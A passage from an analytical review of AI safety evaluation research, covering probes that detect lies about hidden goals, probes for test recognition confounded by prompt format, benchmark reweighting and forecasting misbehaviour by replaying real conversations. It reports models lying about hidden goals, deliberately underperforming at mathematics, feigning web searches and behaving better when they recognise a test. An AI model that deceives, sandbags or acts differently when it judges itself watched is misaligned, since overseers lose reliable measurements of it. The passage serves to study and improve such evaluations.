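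The other studies don't establish whether more varied training data helps. Kumar's four styles added examples as well as variety, so the effects of the two can't be separated. When Cooney and colleagues trained the standard probe on the more varied data from Natarajan and colleagues' study, its median balanced accuracy fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81.

### FIBS probes on hidden goals

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested their probes on seven of the UK institute's test models and one of their own. In one comparison, two models denied having the same hidden goal, but only one of them had it. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, so neither the format nor an instruction could reveal which denial was a lie. The probe's AUC was 0.995, and at a threshold set in advance it flagged 94 per cent of the lies and 3 per cent of the honest denials. This is the best evidence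 in these studies that a probe can detect something about the model's own state.

The results were less consistent across all eight models. The AUC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of them, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two gender models, and 0.63 for the model that underperforms at mathematics. All but the last are higher than the 0.75 that Cooney and colleagues reported, but the tests differ. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only lies that a monitor of the model's reasoning had flagged and honest denials that it had not flagged, which removes unclear cases from both classes.

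A much simpler method did about as well, with a median AUC of 0.913 compared with 0.908 for the probe. After each denial, the researchers asked the model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to the admitting and denying answers. For these models, there is little sign that a complex probe with a large training set extracts more information than the model's own answer probabilities provide.

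The low scores are hard to interpret. The probe's AUC on the mathematics model rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the deliberate errors. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that without such a reminder the model doesn't believe it has the hidden goal, so its denial isn't a lie. Their own test model raises the same problem. It recommends a fictional cloud provider to business customers but not to users of the free version, and denies doing so in both cases. The probe caught 94 per cent of the denials to business customers and 2 per cent of those to free users. Either the model holds the belief only in the first setting, or the probe misses it in the second. Deciding between these explanations would require a separate measure of belief. If researchers explain every failure by saying the model lacked the belief, no result could count against the probe.

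### Format and test recognition

Studies of test recognition have a similar problem with their labels. Benchmark questions often have four lettered options, which messages to a chatbot usually lack. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) examined whether probes that separate tests from ordinary use respond to a prompt's purpose or only to its layout.

She crossed context (test or ordinary use) with format (structured or casual) to make four groups of prompts. The structured tests came from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. The casual tests were the opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a benchmark of conversational reasoning. The casual prompts from ordinary use were first messages from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote suitable ShareGPT messages as benchmark questions to make the structured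 prompts from ordinary use.

Raw ShareGPT messages had a median length of 113 characters, compared with 248 for the benchmark questions. A probe could have used this difference to tell them apart, so Devbunova sampled the messages to match the benchmarks' distribution of lengths, which left 1,076 of each. She then trained linear probes on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. She trained the standard probe only on the structured tests and casual ShareGPT messages, as in earlier studies, and a second probe on all four groups. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as tests.

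| Context and format | Examples | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test, structured | MMLU, ARC, GSM8K | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Test, casual | MuTual | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Ordinary use, casual | ShareGPT | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary use, structured | rewritten ShareGPT | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The design makes it possible to separate the two effects. The average effect of format for the standard probe is

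½[(98.8 − 0.0) + (94.5 − 0.0)] = 96.7 points,

and the average effect of context is

½[(98.8 − 94.5) + (0.0 − 0.0)] = 2.2 points.

For the probe trained on all four groups, the effects were 2.9 and 95.7 points. The standard probe had learned to recognise almost nothing but the layout of a benchmark. Formal language made no difference, since the standard probe classified almost none of the messages as tests when DeepSeek-V3 rewrote them in an academic tone but kept their structure.

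DeepSeek-V3 had filled in an answer in some of the rewritten messages, which nearly hid part of this result. The probe at first classified only 55 to 70 per cent of the rewritten multiple-choice questions as tests. After Devbunova removed the answers, it classified 94 to 95 per cent as tests. Rewriting examples to break one correlation can introduce another feature that affects the result.

### Limits of the two-by-two design

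Devbunova concludes that the second probe learned the context once format no longer predicted the label. Breaking the link between format and label follows the same principle as balancing by source and label, and it clearly removed the format shortcut. The evidence that the probe learned to recognise tests is much weaker. The 7.2 per cent comes from held-out prompts from the same four groups. All the prompts from ordinary use still derive from ShareGPT and none of the tests do, so a probe could score well by recognising ShareGPT's topics, even after a change of format.

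The MuTual result is some evidence for this. The probe classified every opening line as a test, although each line is just something a person might say and the test question is missing. Devbunova describes these lines as an approximation to a conversational test. If the text contains no sign of a test, a score of 100 per cent is more likely to reflect the source than the context.

She also tried both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, which were not in the training data. Both probes classified every prompt as ordinary use, although the two datasets exist to test models. A bare harmful request looks the same whether it comes from a researcher or a user, so this result could be considered correct if prompts are labelled by appearance rather than purpose. But the MuTual lines should then have been labelled as ordinary use too.

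A stronger test would use several sources in each of the four groups and hold out each one in turn. It would also use more models, since all these results come from one fairly small model released in 2024. Devbunova claims only that the usual probes can't show that models recognise tests, not that models can't recognise them.

The same link between format and context complicates other evidence that models recognise tests. Devbunova cites a 2025 study by Needham and co-authors in which leading models judged whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. The models' AUC was about 0.83, compared with about 0.92 for people. The transcripts therefore contain usable clues, but format may be one of them. Chaudhary and co-authors found that probes for test recognition did better on larger models, across a range from 270 million to 70 billion parameters, but this could mean only that larger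 models represent format more clearly. In another 2025 study, Nguyen and co-authors found that their probes consistently classified safety benchmarks as tests. This is the opposite of Devbunova's result, so probes trained on different data can disagree completely about the same kind of prompt.

Changing a model's activations can show whether a direction in them affects its behaviour, which a probe's accuracy can't show. Hua and co-authors trained a model to behave differently in tests, then found a direction in its activations whose removal suppressed that behaviour. The direction therefore affected what that model did, though it may also have represented other things. But the researchers had deliberately trained the model to behave this way, so the experiment does not show that ordinary training produces the behaviour.

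## Measuring a language model's behaviour on test sets from different sources

A language model's score can change when the model has not, because it also depends on which prompts are in the test. Suppose a model responds harmfully to 2 per cent of prompts in common categories of harm and 30 per cent in rare ones. If rare categories make up 14 per cent of the test, the overall rate of harmful responses is

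0.86 × 2 + 0.14 × 30 = 5.9 per cent.

If they make up 39 per cent, it is

0.61 × 2 + 0.39 × 30 = 12.9 per cent.

The mix of categories can also affect which of two models looks safer. A second model that responds harmfully to 5 per cent of prompts in common categories and 15 per cent in rare ones has overall rates of 6.4 per cent on the first test and 8.9 per cent on the second. It looks slightly worse than the first model on the first test and much better on the second. The ranking reverses once rare categories make up more than one sixth of the test.

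### Combining test sets into one score

Evaluators can combine a fixed model's results on several test sets into one score, much as developers can merge training datasets. This assumes that the test sets use the same definition of harm and that their combined mix of prompts is the right one to measure the model on.

The shares of 14 and 39 per cent come from Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*. They retrained versions of three open models (8 to 9 billion parameters) that had been stripped of their safety training. The training data were pairs of safe and unsafe responses, and they compared ordinary training with a staged method that moves from easy pairs to hard ones. They then used GPT-4o-mini to sort the training prompts and the prompts of three benchmarks (AdvBench, SorryBench and HEx-PHI) into twelve categories. The table gives some of the results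 in per cent, pooled over the three models.

| Category | Share of training prompts | Share of test prompts | Harmful responses, ordinary training | Harmful responses, staged training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 26.1 | 24.8 | 21.6 | 2.6 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 27.4 | 17.3 | 7.1 | 1.4 |
| Malware and cyberattacks | 2.1 | 11.8 | 24.2 | 3.8 |
| Fraud and deception | 2.5 | 6.4 | 36.2 | 4.5 |
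| Other, or not clearly harmful | 10.6 | 4.4 | 51.8 | 32.1 |
| All seven rare categories | 14.0 | 38.6 | 29.7 | 7.5 |
| All five common categories | 86.3 | 61.3 | 16.5 | 4.4 |

With the tests' mix of categories, the overall rates are 21.6 per cent for ordinary training and 5.6 per cent for staged training. Using the training data's mix instead would lower the first rate to 19.2 per cent and raise the second to 6.4 per cent. The rates move in opposite directions mainly because the "other" category, where the staged models still do badly, is more than twice as common in the training data as in the tests. Knowing that a test has more prompts from rare categories is therefore not enough to predict whether a score will rise or fall.

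The rate of 5.6 per cent is lower than all three of the staged models' averages in the paper's main results, which were 5.9 per cent on AdvBench, 8.7 on HEx-PHI and 15.2 on SorryBench. No weighting of the three benchmarks could give 5.6, so the category figures may come from different training runs.

GPT-4o-mini judged the responses on all three benchmarks, so differences between judges can't explain differences between the benchmarks. But when two of the researchers reviewed 100 responses that it had labelled safe, they considered 13 of them unsafe, so the true rates of unsafe responses are probably higher for both training methods.

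### Weighting items to match real use

Evaluators can give test items importance weights, much as they can resample training data, so that each category counts as much as it does in real use. If rare categories make up 39 per cent of the test but only 1 per cent of real prompts, the first model's rates of 2 per cent on common categories and 30 per cent on rare ones give a weighted rate of 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 30, or 2.3 per cent.

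This assumes that someone knows the real shares and that the test prompts in each category resemble the real ones. As in training, the estimate is also noisy if a few items carry most of the weight.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79 per cent relied mainly or only on pass-or-fail rates. They suggest a correction for how often each kind of request occurs:

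estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real prompts.

The example uses Claude 3 Haiku, an older model. The refusal rates come from a benchmark called AIR 2024. The shares of real prompts come from WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people had with ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the formula to these figures.

| Category | Refusal rate, per cent | Real prompts per 100,000 | Estimated unrefused prompts per 100,000 |
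|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8 | 50 | 1.1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1 | 140 | 6.9 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6 | 790 | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8 | 5,930 | 901 |

The paper's own figures are 1,150 for violence and 120 for sexual content, but these do not follow from its formula and put the two categories in the wrong order. Its main argument still holds after the correction. The refusal rates all lie between 80 and 98 per cent, but the estimated frequencies differ by a factor of about 800.

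These are still rough estimates of harm. The formula counts every response that isn't a refusal as harmful, and assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as it refuses the benchmark's requests. It also gives a sexual story the same weight as instructions for an attack. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and Yu and colleagues found a principled justification for the levels in 14 of those 36.

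### Differences that the weights leave out

Weighting corrects only for differences that someone has recorded. Suppose a test has the same mix of recorded categories as real use, but nobody recorded whether each prompt came late in a long conversation. Late prompts make up 10 per cent of the test and 40 per cent of real use. The model responds harmfully to 5 per cent of early prompts and 45 per cent of late ones, so its overall rate is 9 per cent on the test and 21 per cent in use. Because the recorded categories match, every weight is 1 and the weighted estimate stays at 9 per cent.

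Statisticians call this omitted variable bias. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, point out that it also arises when the information is in the text but the numerical representation used to compute the weights has lost it. They adapt a bound from earlier work on causal inference:

|estimated loss − true loss| ≤ ρ C_Y C_D σ ν.

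- σ² is the average squared error in predicting the model's loss on each item from the recorded variables.
- ν² is the average squared weight.
- C_Y² is the share of σ² that the omitted variables would explain.
- C_D² is the proportion by which the omitted variables would increase ν².
- ρ measures how closely the changes that the omitted variables would make to the predicted losses go with the changes they would make to the weights.

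The data determine σ and ν, but a developer has to assume values for the other three. In the example, count a harmful response as a loss of 1 and any other response as 0. Then σ² is 0.09 × 0.91, or 0.082, and ν² is 1. With the position in the conversation recorded, late prompts would get a weight of 4 and early ones a weight of 0.67, which would double the average squared weight, so C_D² is 1. The position explains 17.6 per cent of σ², and ρ is 1. The bound is therefore

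√(0.176 × 1 × 0.082 × 1) = 0.12,

so the true rate could be as high as 9 + 12 = 21 per cent. Here the worst case is exactly right, because a single yes-or-no variable causes the whole difference. Usually the true error would be smaller than the bound. The result also assumes that weights based on all the variables, recorded and omitted, would remove the bias.

Lin and colleagues used GPT-4.1's results on MATH, a set of competition problems, to estimate how well it would do on two modified versions of the set. One version changes details such as the numbers, and the other changes the reasoning a problem requires. They made the estimates using weights together with a model that predicts GPT-4.1's loss. The estimates were too optimistic for both versions, and more so for the one that required new reasoning.

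A wide enough bound included the true performance, but the researchers found that width by comparing the bound with the true performance. A developer without answers for the target could instead hide a recorded variable, measure how far the estimate moves, and assume that the unrecorded variables matter about as much. This is a sensible starting point, but the unrecorded variables could matter more.

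There is also no obvious default value. In a separate experiment, Lin and colleagues trained small models to minimise the worst case, and the product ρC_YC_D that worked best was about 0.8 for rating the sentiment of sentences but 0.06 for detecting hate speech on a new website.

### Tests unlike the safety training data

Testing a model on prompts unlike those in its safety training is the counterpart of holding out a source. This assumes that the test prompts do differ from the training prompts, and in ways that future prompts might.

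The first assumption is easy to check if the training data are available. Kumar and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish their training prompts from those of each benchmark. Its AUC was 0.998 for AdvBench, 0.978 for SorryBench and 0.964 for HEx-PHI, compared with 0.503 for two random halves of the training data. The benchmarks are clearly different sources from the training data, though the classifier may have detected only a difference in writing style.

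A benchmark can be easy to tell apart from the training data without being hard for the models. AdvBench was the easiest to tell apart, but after ordinary training the models responded harmfully to an average of 21 per cent of its prompts, compared with 27 per cent of SorryBench's.

A test on the training sources would have missed large differences between training methods. Kumar and colleagues also measured how often a model gave the safe response in a new pair a higher probability than the unsafe one. For Qwen3-8B, this was 86.1 per cent after ordinary training and 86.0 per cent after a simpler form of curriculum training. But the average rate of harmful responses on the three benchmarks was 38 per cent after ordinary training and 19 per cent after the curriculum training. The difference in measures may explain part of this contrast, because choosing between two given responses is a different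 task from writing one.

The safest model on one set of prompts may not be the safest on another. In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) used published results for 44 models on 393 harmful requests from HELM Safety, a collection of safety benchmarks. They held out some categories of harm, chose the model with the fewest harmful responses on the remaining categories, and compared it with the model that did best on the held-out ones. The table gives average percentages of harmful responses.

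| Models to choose from | Model chosen on other categories | Best model in hindsight | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.0 | 18.7 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 19.5 | 12.8 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 16.2 | 6.5 | 9.7 |
| 44 | 11.3 | 0.0 | 11.3 |

Some difference would appear even without any shift, because the model that is best in hindsight is best partly by chance. But when Bhatti and Vaddina divided the requests at random, the difference was only 0.3 to 3.0 points, so most of the difference under shift comes from the change of categories. The size of that difference is uncertain because HELM Safety has only seven categories. With two models to choose from, it ranged from 1.3 to 11.8 points depending on which categories were missing.

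The study examines safety routers, which send each request to whichever of several models should handle it most safely. At least one major benchmark compares routers with the single model that turned out to be best. The router in this experiment gave 3.6 to 8.2 points more harmful responses than that model, but 0.7 to 3.1 points fewer than a model a developer could have chosen in advance. Most of this small advantage came from choosing a different single model, since the router seldom varied its choice between requests.

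Choosing the model with the fewest harmful responses can also mean choosing one that refuses more harmless requests. Of the 44 models, the one with the fewest harmful responses refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model. A test set that contains only harmful requests can't measure this.

### Shifts in users' prompts

The users of a deployed model change, and so do their requests. Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied this in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, using 479,000 English conversations from WildChat. They varied the training data as well as the test data, unlike the other studies in this section.

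The researchers divided the prompts by period, by type of user (when people joined and how much they used the service) and by location, which gave 192 combinations of training and test data. They fine-tuned three base models, Llama3-8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5, on each of 27 training sets, producing 81 models. They then compared each model with one fine-tuned on other prompts from the same group as the test prompts. Both models answered the same 100 test prompts, and GPT-4o chose the better answer or declared a tie.

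The paper reports a "73% average loss", meaning that a model lost an average of 73 per cent of its comparisons with a rival model. The figure measures how often the model did worse, not by how much, but it is easy to misread as a 73 per cent fall in performance. A model whose answers were always slightly worse would lose 100 per cent of comparisons, while one that was much worse on half the prompts and equal on the rest would lose 50 per cent.

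The average also combines very different results. The table shows the outcomes in per cent, averaged over the three base models. It also shows MAUVE, a measure of similarity that is lower for prompts that are less alike and was 0.96 for random samples of prompts.

| Difference between training and test prompts | Similarity (MAUVE) | Lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 0.54 | 44 | 37 | 16 |
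| Type of user | 0.61 | 87 | 2 | 9 |
| Location | 0.05 | 88 | 1 | 9 |

Models trained on older prompts lost only slightly more often than they won, although they lost more as the gap in time grew. Models trained on prompts from other types of user or other places lost almost every comparison that wasn't a tie. The measured shift does not explain this difference, because prompts from different types of user were slightly more alike than prompts from different periods, yet models trained on other types of user lost twice as often as those trained on older prompts.

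One likely reason is that the comparisons were not equally demanding. For the tests over time, the comparison model trained on a sample from all periods up to that of the test, including those the older model had trained on. For the other tests, the two models trained on separate groups. Heavy users also tended to reuse templates, so the training data for a comparison model trained on their prompts may have included near-copies of the test prompts. Language may have affected the location tests, since one of the paper's examples from Paris is in French, although the researchers meant to keep only English prompts.

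These results matter most for a small model fine-tuned on one group's prompts and then offered to another group. They are weaker evidence about general-purpose chatbots, whose training covers many groups. They concern the quality of answers, not their safety.

### Replaying real conversations

A developer can build a test from real prompts instead of weighting an artificial test to resemble real use. The test still won't resemble real use if the developer selects the hardest cases. OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, include a test called Challenging Prompts, which uses real prompts that earlier models handled badly. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI warns that the error rates on this test do not represent average traffic.

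*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports rates of undesirable content for several of OpenAI's models, both on challenging prompts and in actual use. GPT-5.1 produced hateful content in response to 15.9 per cent of the relevant challenging prompts, but in 38 of every 100,000 replies in actual use. The rate on challenging prompts was therefore about 400 times higher. For sexual content it was about 125 times higher, so no single factor converts one rate into the other.

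Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, tried a more representative test. It works as follows:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, after removing information that identifies users.
2. Cut each conversation off after a randomly chosen message from the user.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, then measure how often each known kind occurs.
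5. After release, apply the same measurements to real conversations with the new model and compare.

They applied this to four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, using about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from disallowed content to lying about tool use. Across 60 forecasts for three of the releases, predicted and actual frequencies had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

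The method was better than Challenging Prompts at predicting whether a kind of disallowed content would become more or less common. In the 13 cases where the actual frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method got the direction right 12 times and Challenging Prompts 7 times. Three of the six cases that Challenging Prompts missed were ties, because no model failed any of its prompts about extremism.

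For GPT-5.4, however, the method did not beat a simple forecast that frequencies would stay the same as for the previous model. It was closer for 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It was closer for 8 of the 11 categories whose frequencies changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but a developer can't know in advance which categories those will be.

The statistical evidence against Challenging Prompts is also modest. The forecasts that the researchers registered before GPT-5.4's release were not significantly better than those from Challenging Prompts (p = 0.13). After the release, but before looking at the outcomes, the researchers improved the simulation and filed new forecasts, which were significantly better (p = 0.006). They later corrected an error in their calculations for Challenging Prompts, which raised this p-value to 0.047.

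The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. To find the cause of such errors, they also had GPT-5.4 continue real conversations between people and GPT-5.4. Any difference from its actual behaviour then had to come from the simulation, for example from tools that worked differently. Differences between the old and new conversations contributed less to the errors. Without the simulation's faults, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

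Tools are hard to simulate because their results depend on things outside the conversation, such as the files on a user's computer. Letting an unreleased model act on real systems could cause the harm that the test is supposed to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 imitate the tools for about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. When another copy of GPT-5.4 was asked which of two sessions was real, it chose the simulated one in 11.6 per cent of cases. After the researchers gave the imitating model the original session, a copy of the code, records of past tool results and read-only access to the network, the rate rose to 49.5 per cent, about the same as guessing.

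Outsiders don't have access to OpenAI's conversations, so the researchers repeated the test with 100,000 conversations from WildChat. The forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Prompts written for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are evidently still somewhat useful for testing much newer models.

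### Limits of tests from real use

Even a random sample of real conversations leaves out some kinds of use. Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts, software that uses the model directly, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who had not agreed to the use of their data. If the excluded conversations contain different requests, the forecasts have the same omitted-variable problem as a weighted test. The sample also can't contain requests that people will make only once a new model can handle them.

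Samples can also miss rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of a million. For GPT-5.4, the researchers looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 real replies, and could claim to detect only those that occurred at least three times in 100,000. They suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily, then using weights to correct the rates.

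A successful forecast also doesn't prove that the measured rates are correct. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies both before and after release. If it missed half of the deceptive replies both times, the forecast would look accurate even though the true rate was twice the measured rate.

### When a model recognises the test

Tests drawn from real use have another advantage if models behave better when they recognise a test. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models' awareness of being tested had already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which look for behaviour such as deception and sabotage. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0 to about 8 per cent when researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of being tested. The suppression may have had other effects too, so the rate in ordinary use may not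 be 8 per cent.

Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to compare conventional tests with real conversations. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each transcript came from a test, and searched the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested or about how someone might be checking its work. The table gives the results as percentages of transcripts.

| Measure | Real conversations | Conventional tests |
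|---|---|---|
| Separate copy identifies a test | 5.38 | 98.9 to 100 |
| Reasoning mentions being tested | 0.018 | 1.2 to 26.8 (alignment tests only) |
| Reasoning considers how someone checks its work | 0.12 | 0.84 to 76.0 |

All three rates for replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real ones. The model's remarks about testing were also more likely to affect its decisions in the alignment tests than in the replayed conversations, according to the program that graded its reasoning.

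The first measure has the same weakness as the probes that respond to a prompt's format. The copy's reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py", and it often mistook real homework requests for tests. The measure shows that the transcripts are easy to tell apart, but not that GPT-5.2 was considering whether it was being tested while it worked. Remarks in the model's own reasoning are better evidence of that, though a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

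In this experiment, GPT-5.2 continued only its own earlier conversations with people. A new model would have to continue conversations containing another model's replies, and might detect that it had not written them.
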